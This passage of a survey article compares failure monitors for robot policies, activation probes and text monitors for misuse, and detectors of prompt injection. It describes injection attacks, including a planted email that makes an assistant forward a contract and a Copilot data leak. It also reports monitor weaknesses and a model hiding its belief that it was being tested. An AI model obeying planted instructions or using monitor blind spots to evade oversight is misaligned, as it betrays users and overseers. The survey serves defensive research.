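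| FIPER, observation part | Images | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FIPER, action part | Plans | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Sentinel's consistency score | Plans | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| FAIL-Detect density | Activations | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| SAFE | Activations | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On known tasks in simulation, images were almost as informative as activations and more informative than plans. On new tasks, the novelty scores predicted failure much less accurately, whether they used images or activations, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. The probe did not get much worse, perhaps because being halfway through one task is similar in some way to being halfway through another.

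The comparison on real hardware is less certain than it looks in the table, because each task had only 20 runs. For known tasks on the real robot, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for the density on activations. But a plain average of its six task results gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the density, which reverses the order. Much of the reversal comes from one task, pouring coffee beans, where the probe scored 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during ordinary movements, and that a few spilled beans may be too small in the picture to change the activations much.

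The probe's advantage seems to come partly from π0.5's training on robot actions. The same kind of probe detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.93 when fitted to π0.5 and 0.88 when fitted to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on. Most of the signal was therefore present in PaliGemma, which had never controlled a robot.

SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on a VLA's activations from failed as well as successful runs. It labels every moment of a failed run "failure". Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels many good movements. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and fail only when placing it in the bowl.

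Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from whole runs marked as successes or failures, but it has to work out for itself where each failure lies. For every pair of a failed and a successful run, training applies the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the detector's score and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.2. Only the peaks count, so the detector is free to give the carrot's pickup a low score. A second penalty encourages scores to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it, since a robot that has gone wrong seldom recovers.

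In simulated tasks with the VLA OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on known tasks and 83% on new ones. The better version of SAFE reached 82% and 78%, the Mahalanobis distance 67% and 51%, and an adapted form of Sentinel's score 67% and 62%. When Park and colleagues instead gave every moment the label of its whole run and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Novelty scores didn't always get worse on new tasks. With π0.5, one based on the nearest familiar examples rose from 54% on known tasks to 70% on new ones, just below Hide-and-Seek's 71%.

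These gains depend on having failures to learn from. A hospital can't collect a surgical robot's failures the way a laboratory can by letting an arm drop carrots repeatedly. Where failures can't reasonably be collected, the consistency score, the density and the progress probe can still be used.

### Why the results disagree

How well an observation monitor predicts failure depends heavily on how often the robot copes with the change. At the success rates in Sentinel's main test, 100 runs with familiar boxes and 100 with changed ones would include 68 failures and 132 successes. A detector that flagged every changed box and no familiar one would catch 59 of the failures but also flag 41 of the successes. In the blanket task, where success fell from 98% to 3%, the same kind of detector would catch 97 of 99 failures and flag only 3 of 101 successes. Agia and colleagues report no observation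 monitor for the blanket task, but one that recognized the changed positions would have done very well. So researchers can unintentionally favor either kind of monitor through their choice of changes.

The scores also depend on the policy being monitored. In the toy kitchen, the activation score was perfect with X-VLA but reached only 0.62 with π0.5, where it also varied widely with the choice of fixed noise. Sentinel's score was nearly perfect with X-VLA in simulation, but on the real arm it ranged from 0.18 on the drawer task to 0.98 on the cups. Seligmann and colleagues ran Sentinel with 32 sampled plans at each step, while its inventors used 256 for tasks with many solutions. Sentinel may therefore have done poorly in later comparisons partly because running it properly on a large model takes so much computation.

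Even with the same runs and the same monitors, which monitor does better can depend on the measure. In VLA-FAIL's simulated tests with X-VLA, action consistency had the larger precision-recall area in all four groups of tasks. But with thresholds set from 100 successful runs, the activation score had the better balanced accuracy in three of the four. In the group with the longest tasks, it reached 99%, against 70% for action consistency. This can happen when a few successful runs get the highest activation scores of all, which greatly reduces the precision-recall area but causes only a few false alarms.

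A run's length can also reveal failure, because a successful robot often finishes early while a failing one continues until time runs out. Seligmann and colleagues therefore ran every test to its time limit, even after the robot had succeeded. Otherwise, a running total like Sentinel's can pass its threshold simply because a failed run lasts longer. The progress probe's score also depends directly on elapsed time. At one and a half times the average length, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. Taking too long is a sign of trouble, but a plain timer can detect it without access to the robot's cameras, plans or activations.

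## What does reading a language model's activations add to reading its text?

A robot's movements show only a little of what its model has computed, so it makes sense to read the model's activations. A language model's text shows much more, because its instructions, reasoning and commands are all written down, and a second language model can read them. Activations are worth monitoring if they reveal something that a reader of the text would miss, or reveal the same thing sooner or with less computation.

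### How a probe scores a conversation

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. A simple probe reads this list, the activation vector $h_j$, from one layer:

1. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a constant, which gives token $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot h_j + b$.
2. It combines the token scores into one score $S$ for the conversation, for example by taking their mean or their maximum.
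3. It raises an alarm if $S$ is above a threshold.

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. With $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.8, 0.3, -0.4)$ and $b = -1$, the token's score is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.2 - 1 = 0.1$.

To find $w$ and $b$, the builder needs conversations with labels, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless. Training minimizes

$$-\,y \log \sigma(S) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big),$$

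where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. A harmful conversation with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88 and a small penalty, 0.13. If its score is −2, the penalty is 2.13. The language model itself doesn't change.

An activation anomaly detector responds to anything unusual, but a probe responds only to changes along the direction $w$. If an unfamiliar invoice shifts the activations by some vector $u$, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot u$, which is zero when $u$ is at right angles to $w$. The Portuguese invoice could therefore greatly raise an anomaly detector's score without changing a fraud probe's score. For the same reason, the probe misses a new kind of fraud that doesn't resemble the labelled ones.

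Builders can avoid the need for labelled examples by choosing single neurons that respond to the kind of text they want to detect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A second model that reads the text

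The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that reads a written policy along with the prompt, the response or both, and returns a verdict. Changing the policy means rewriting a paragraph, rather than collecting new labels and retraining as a probe requires. Each probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those activations.

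Text monitors cost more to run than activation probes. A text monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of every conversation, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. This accuracy is modest, and the best text monitors are much larger.

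The main model can also serve as its own text monitor, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to process the instruction and write a brief answer. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't show how much misuse both missed.

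### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tried to make probes good enough for Google's public models. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, their probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processed a prompt, but didn't monitor its responses. The task is difficult because harmless requests can look very similar to harmful ones. For example, a student may ask how attackers broke into a particular company in 2017, or a programmer may ask for a review of code with a security hole.

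The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. In these long prompts, a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the evidence of harm. Suppose a prompt has 50 harmful tokens that score 4 and 50 ordinary ones that score −2. The mean is 1, so a threshold of 0 flags the prompt. If the attacker adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, also scoring −2, the mean drops to almost exactly −2. The maximum is still 4, so it seems the obvious replacement for the mean.

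But using the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any single token can trigger one. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause one 59% of the time.

An attention probe tries to solve the problem with a weighted average, in which the weights also depend on the activations, so that relevant tokens can count for more. It still missed 88% of the long attacks, because a very large number of small weights can outweigh a few large ones. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes the weighted average over ten tokens at a time,

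$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

and takes the highest value of $\bar v_t$ as the score for the prompt. Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. With equal weights, a single stray token that scores 6 among neighbors at −2 gives an average of only −1.2, while ten harmful tokens in a row at 4 give an average of 4. Text outside the window can't dilute the result.

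| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
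| Attention probe, ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column also covers other tests, including disguised attacks. In that column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Training on long prompts also fixed the ordinary attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

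The probes' errors on conversations that turned harmful over several messages were harder to fix. The windowed probe missed about twice as many of these attacks as Flash did. The linear probe with a moving average missed few, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues had only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 training examples, so training on more of them might help. A short window may also be poorly suited to attacks in which no single passage looks harmful.

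Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models, but their results put Flash and Pro slightly ahead of every probe. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the order could change. The probes, however, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also got a lower error than either method alone by sending the probe's least certain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

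The comparison also favors the probes because the researchers trained them on labelled cyberattack prompts, while the text monitors received only written instructions. Eight alternative instructions made no significant difference, but the researchers didn't train a text monitor on the same examples.

### Detecting cyber misuse while the model writes

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that produces a new score at every token of both requests and responses. It monitors Beam, a large language model made by their company, Reflection AI, during long sessions in which the model can run commands.

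The training data came from 52,387 conversations. About half were from real use of deployed systems, and most of the others came from an automated attacker that tried to persuade models to do harmful tasks. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action with the reasoning behind it. It then answered a series of policy questions about each chunk, following both answers when the answer was unclear, and labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced about a million labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

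The probe reduces the 5,120 activations per token from one of Beam's layers to 64 features. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates with each token, so a command's score can depend on what the user asked for earlier. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

Labelling each chunk of a conversation, rather than the conversation as a whole, helped probes find where the harm was. Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes on the two kinds of label and measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. For harmful requests, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 and those trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. For identifying harmful conversations as a whole, conversation labels were slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95.

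They compared the finished probe with three general-purpose language models that read the text. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set of data. On the test data, the results were as follows:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations found | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
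| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding individual harmful chunks, but the two were nearly tied on whole conversations. The conversation results matter more if an alarm suspends the user's account, and the chunk results matter more if it blocks one response and lets the session continue. The near tie also depends on the threshold. When the monitors could flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the probe found 80% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 found 65%.

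The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, though it kept its lead when the researchers compared the monitors at equal false-alarm rates. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in conversations that were harmless throughout. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of the false alarms in harmful conversations and thought many did contain harm that the labelling model had missed. The probe's memory may also keep its score high for a while after a harmful request.

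The activations may not explain the whole lead, because the probe also learned from a million decisions by the same labelling process that later graded it. It could therefore learn which cases that process labels harmful. The text monitors had to infer this from a written policy, with one call per chunk. A text model trained on the same million labels would be a better comparison, and it might close much of the gap.

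The probe also lost its lead on 1,750 isolated requests from a public cybersecurity test, where all three text monitors did better at false-alarm rates below 10%. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions and the text monitors flagged at most 0.09%, although the text monitors judged each session as a whole instead of checking it continuously.

The probe's speed advantage is more certain. A text monitor must wait for a complete passage and then read it, while the probe's score is available almost as soon as the model produces a token. In 56% of the harmful test conversations, the probe's first alarm came within the first harmful chunk, and in another 10% it came earlier. It came later in 28%, and 6% had no alarm. An alarm within the chunk can still come before the command runs, because the chunk often includes the reasoning that leads up to the command.

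Running the probe takes extra computing power. With 64 simultaneous users, giving the probe its own graphics processor reduced Beam's total output by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about a fifth because the system now used five processors instead of four. When the probe shared the existing four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. This added delay is still short compared with having a second model read every passage.

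### Running the same text through the model again

A probe that detects cyberattacks may depend on whether the model recognizes an attack, or only on the words in the text. Activations encode the text that produced them, so either kind of probe could have a high AUROC. If the probe depends only on the words, it is a text monitor that takes little compute, and nothing about it suggests it will work when the text looks innocent.

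One simple way to check whether activations add anything is to give the same task to a crude text classifier. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this for probes that predicted whether files were locked during an agent's session. The probes' balanced accuracy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that only weighted the words in the transcript. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

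Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, designed a more demanding test. They gave language models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. They ran each prompt with and without a hint that suggested an answer, such as the user's own opinion, and kept the cases in which the model gave the suggested answer when the hint was present. The monitor had to predict whether the model had answered differently without the hint.

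The correct label depends on a second run that the transcript doesn't contain, so no one can determine it from the transcript alone. This makes the task useful for finding information that is in the activations but not in the text. The models answered with one letter and wrote no reasoning.

Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on activations from four versions of each conversation:

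- The original version kept the activations from the conversation in which the model gave its answer.
- In the replayed version, the text was the same, but it followed an instruction telling the model that this was a replay of an earlier conversation.
- The quoted version put the whole exchange, word for word, inside a single message from the user.
- The paraphrased version expressed the same content in different words.

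All four monitors had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. They were small sets of extra weights attached to the language model, a more flexible design than a linear probe. The weights became active only after the conversation ended, so they could use the stored computations from every layer without altering them. To check that the monitors could read something absent from the text, the researchers gave a vector a random plus or minus sign and added it to the activations. The monitors learned to identify the sign.

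The AUROCs for the hint task were these:

| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replayed text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Quoted text | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin alone | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations were the best source with every model, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B the lead was about 0.004, which could be due to chance. So anyone who runs the same model over the same text later can recover most of what a monitor can learn from the original activations. The exact wording mattered more than the original computation, since using the paraphrases lowered performance by between 0.07 and 0.10.

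The last row uses a very simple kind of inside information. It compares the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers,

$$\log p(\text{other answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}).$$

If the model chose the suggested answer by 55% to 45%, the margin is −0.2, and the hint may well have changed the model's answer. If it chose it by 99% to 1%, the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have chosen it without the hint. The margin alone did nearly as well as a trained monitor, and with Qwen3-32B it matched the quoted text.

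In a second task, an agent reviewed proposed code changes, some of which came with a planted note claiming that a human had already approved them. With Qwen3-14B, the margin was almost useless. Its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the original activations and 0.93 for the replayed text. With Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC was 0.82 for the margin and 0.80 for the original activations, a difference too small to rank them.

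The original activations were more valuable in a minority of cases. Oldfield and colleagues separately analyzed the anecdotes where paraphrasing had changed whether the hint made a difference, which were 17% of the test cases for Qwen3-14B. All the monitors did worse on these, and the AUROC of the answer margin fell by up to 0.275. The monitor trained on original activations did best with every model, often with a larger lead than in the full test. The details of the original run seem to matter more when a decision is close enough for small changes in wording to reverse it.

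The control is limited because the same language model processed the text in all four versions, so each monitor could draw on that model's knowledge and habits. The experiment shows that the original run adds little to a rerun, but not that a different model could do equally well by reading the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues do cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text alone. Because the answers were single letters, the experiment also doesn't test long sessions, where a model may form a plan early and act on it much later.

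The activations a model produces on the original text may not be the best ones to monitor. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes worked better when researchers added a question about the target behavior before reading the activations. The question makes the model process the text in relation to that behavior. This takes some extra computation, but less than having another model read the whole conversation.

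### When the text is not enough

Activations contain no additional information for someone who has both the exact text and the model, because that person can recompute them. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt activations this way from recorded transcripts, and their monitors worked almost as well on the rebuilt versions as on the originals. The practical question is whether someone with only the text could reach the same conclusion as a monitor that reads the activations.

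A reader of the text could usually detect cyber misuse without seeing the model's activations. Security experts labelled the short prompts in the Gemini study by reading them, and a language model labelled Beam's conversations in the same way. A perfect reader of the text would therefore agree with every label, and no probe could do better. In such cases, the probe's advantages are speed, low cost and training on many examples. These advantages are large enough to decide which monitor a company can afford to run on every conversation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the next.

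Combining the two methods can also improve accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes and a separate text classifier did better together than alone. This suggests that they make different mistakes, but two different text monitors might also do better than one, so the improvement isn't evidence that activations contain information missing from the text.

The case for reading activations is stronger when the label concerns something the model didn't write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write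 this. They supported the finding with independent methods. A text monitor could flag a scenario as artificial, but it couldn't easily detect whether Claude had recognized this too. Researchers build deception probes in the similar hope that a model which writes something false still represents the truth internally.

Descriptions in words can lose some of this information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three methods of turning activations into text. A linear probe could detect information about a hint in the activations, but none of the methods produced text that let a monitor use it. The methods also gave largely different descriptions of the same activations. A probe may therefore be more dependable than a readable explanation for a property that builders can define and label in advance.

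Activations can also help when the available text monitor is weak. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop agents early when their runs were likely to fail. In one test with a small model on a shopping task, the probe achieved savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used a few easily computed features of the agent's behavior. Adding those features to the probe brought no further gain. The comparison didn't include a capable language model reading the transcript, which might have found the same information in the text.

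A text monitor could detect the payment agent's split payment by reading the invoice, the approval rule and the two transfers. A probe might detect it sooner, but only if its training data included similar evasions. The transcript may not show whether the agent split the payment to avoid the rule or because it misunderstood the rule. A probe could help distinguish the two, but training it requires labelled examples of both, and someone has to know the agent's reason in each example.

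## Which monitors catch inputs built to mislead the model?

Sometimes the reason for a bad payment lies outside the agent, because someone wrote the invoice to cause it. An adversary can pick inputs that look ordinary and try again after each failure, so a monitor can't count on attacks looking strange. What a monitor can detect depends on who the adversary is:

- Someone alters a picture of a stop sign so slightly that people notice nothing, but the classifier now reports a speed limit. The input monitor receives a picture that looks normal. An activation monitor may find that the activations don't resemble those of real speed-limit signs. In a car, a behavior monitor could detect that the sign changed from one kind to another between two video frames.
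- A user tries to talk a language model into giving help that its developer forbids, which is known as jailbreaking. An input monitor can search the request for forbidden subjects, a probe can look for signs of harm in the activations, and a behavior monitor can compare the answer with the developer's policy. Comparing it with the user's wishes would be useless, because the user wants the forbidden answer.
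- A third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. This is prompt injection, and the user is usually its victim. An input monitor can examine the material before the agent reads it, an activation monitor can compare the activations before and after, and a behavior monitor can check whether each command serves the user's request.

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaking, where the problem is an instruction's content, from prompt injection, where the problem is its source. If an agent translates a paragraph into French because of an instruction in a web page, that is a security failure even though the translation harms nobody.

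### Do altered images count as unfamiliar?

Guérin and colleagues list adversarial images as one of three kinds of out-of-distribution input, alongside new classes and changed conditions. They say an attack differs from a change in conditions because it is deliberate and designed to be hard to see. But if someone changes random pixels and the classifier makes a few more mistakes, it is hard to say whether that was an attack. Dario and colleagues instead count adversarial images as errors on familiar data.

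A picture altered to mislead the model doesn't come from the process that produced the training data, but simple measurements of it may look normal. For example, if no pixel changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, the average brightness moves by less than 1% of its range. A limit on brightness won't catch that change unless the original picture was already close to the limit.

A team that regards attacks as unfamiliar inputs may expect its novelty monitor to catch them. The perfect novelty detector in the 2022 experiment could flag every altered image, but only because the researchers knew which images they had altered. Dario and colleagues leave attacks to their error detectors, so an attack that doesn't change the answer needs no alarm. But they haven't shown that this works against attacks, because their corrupted runway pictures contained only brightness changes, blur, fog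 and noise.

Other monitors test the model's answer. Guérin and colleagues mention one that transforms the image and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, and another that makes random changes to the network. For video, Dario and colleagues describe monitors that flag objects that suddenly disappear or change label. None of these needs a definition of a normal picture, but a monitor for sudden changes will miss an error that stays the same from frame to frame.

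### When the user is the adversary

Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behavior, while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. The company uses classifiers to screen prompts to its public model, Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, these flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or distillation (training another model on this one's answers). The system can then refuse the request, or pass it to a less capable model and tell the user. If the system passes it on, a student whose innocent biology question was flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

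A monitor that reads the model's answer can flag instructions for an attack regardless of how the user persuaded the model to give them. The misuse probes for Gemini and Beam also address this kind of persuasion.

### A hidden order in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the week's messages. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains new delivery dates and a request to forward the draft contract to an outside address. The assistant can open the contract and send email.

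A text filter receives the message before the assistant does. The wording may look normal, because sentences like "please forward the contract to Anna" are common in office messages. Whether the assistant should act on the message depends on what the user asked for, and many filters don't have that information.

An activation monitor can compare the model's activations before and after it reads the message. If the message leads the model to treat forwarding the contract as part of its task, the activations may change in ways they wouldn't if the message contained only delivery dates.

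A command monitor receives the proposed email with the contract attached. The user asked for a summary, and sending a contract to a stranger doesn't help produce one. The monitor can stop the email without finding the sentence that caused it.

Similar attacks have worked on real products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes an attack in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

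### Filters on the incoming text

Developers often choose a text filter by its score on a public benchmark. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether those scores carry over to the text that agents read. Two of the test collections, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents working in settings such as a bank, an office and an online shop. For each task, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls, which returned only harmless results. Liu then planted instructions in the data, replayed the same calls, and counted any result that changed as injected. A third collection, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

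Liu tested fifteen filters and two general language models acting as judges. The judges also received the user's request and decided whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The table shows a selection. The detection rates are for thresholds that flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same collection. The last column gives the share of harmless tasks in which the monitor would have flagged at least one text at its default threshold.

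| Monitor | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
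| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

PIGuard was the best filter on BIPIA and close to useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with those attacks and 55.8% of the texts with attacks absent from its training data, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, the best filter on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text of the same general form as tool results. Liu found no overlap between the tests and the training data it could check.

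A text filter is a model and can fail on unfamiliar inputs. When a simulated bank returned the message "Password updated.", the text filter PIGuard gave it the highest possible suspicion score. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

Not knowing the user's request causes false alarms too. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the filter Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of malicious texts but also flagged 69% of harmless ones. Many of the harmless texts it flagged were documentation and how-to guides, which are full of instructions. But Liu's judges knew the request and still did worse than the best filters on the agent benchmarks. However, these judges were small models with a single set of instructions.

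### A change of task in the activations

Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to look for the effect of the text on the model. They recorded the activations at the last token twice, after the model had read only the user's request $r$, and after it had read the request together with an outside document $d$. The monitor uses the difference,

$$\Delta = h(r, d) - h(r).$$

The researchers trained a linear probe to separate the differences caused by clean documents from those caused by documents containing an extra task. They also told the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, so that the extra task would show up more clearly. The training data contained only harmless extra tasks, such as trivia questions, but the test data included malicious ones.

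The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six models. It also distinguished a planted question from the same question worked naturally into the text, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" Its AUROC on this task was about 0.99 at later layers but close to chance at an early layer. On a harder private collection, the probe scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text filter trained on similar data. Retraining raised the probe's score to 0.989.

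Long agent sessions give a probe more opportunities to learn cues other than the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath examined the usual test, which compares moments just after an agent has read a planted order with other moments from the attacked sessions. They could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, without any access to the model. The subtraction that Abdelnabi and colleagues used avoids part of this problem because it compares the same conversation with and without the outside text.

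To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath tested them on harmless cases that resembled attacks. They then trained new probes with similar cases among the harmless examples, though never with instructions addressed to people. These are the median shares flagged across six models, at the default threshold and in applications that the probes had trained on:

| Harmless case | Standard probe | Probe with matched training examples |
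|---|---|---|
| The same moment in a session without an attack | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the same format as the attack | 98% | 11% |
| An instruction to a person, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop | 90% | 33% |

With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool results, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of this improvement came from a different way of fitting the classifier. In new applications, the two probes performed almost equally, with the new one catching 82% and the standard one 80%.

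A simple filter that only weighted words could also do well when trained on the better examples. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74% when the builders set each threshold on the new application's own traffic. The probe's advantage was that its threshold still worked in new applications. With thresholds carried over from the old applications, the probe caught 82% and the filter 38%. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool results in many of its products.

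### Noticing an order and obeying it

If the email assistant reads the order to forward the contract but ignores it, the user gets a normal summary. A probe that detects injections should still raise an alarm, but a monitor for hijacked behavior should not. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods of reading a model's internal state and found that they respond differently to failed and successful attacks.

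PIShield is a probe that detects prompt injections. On a Qwen model, it separated failed attacks from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.90, but successful attacks with only 0.64. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. Both patterns also appeared on a Gemma model. A likely explanation is that a blatant order is easy for the model to recognize and therefore easy to refuse. But the successful attacks also differed from the failed ones in wording, and the comparison used versions of the methods adapted to a common format, so it doesn't establish what each method measures.

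A model that recognizes an injection doesn't always refuse it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 moments when a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model wrote that it recognized the risk, then did nothing to guard against it.

A monitor that acts when the email arrives also can't detect a decision that the model hasn't made yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They took agents back to the point where they had just read a planted order and let them continue several times from there. Their measure is

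$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)},$$

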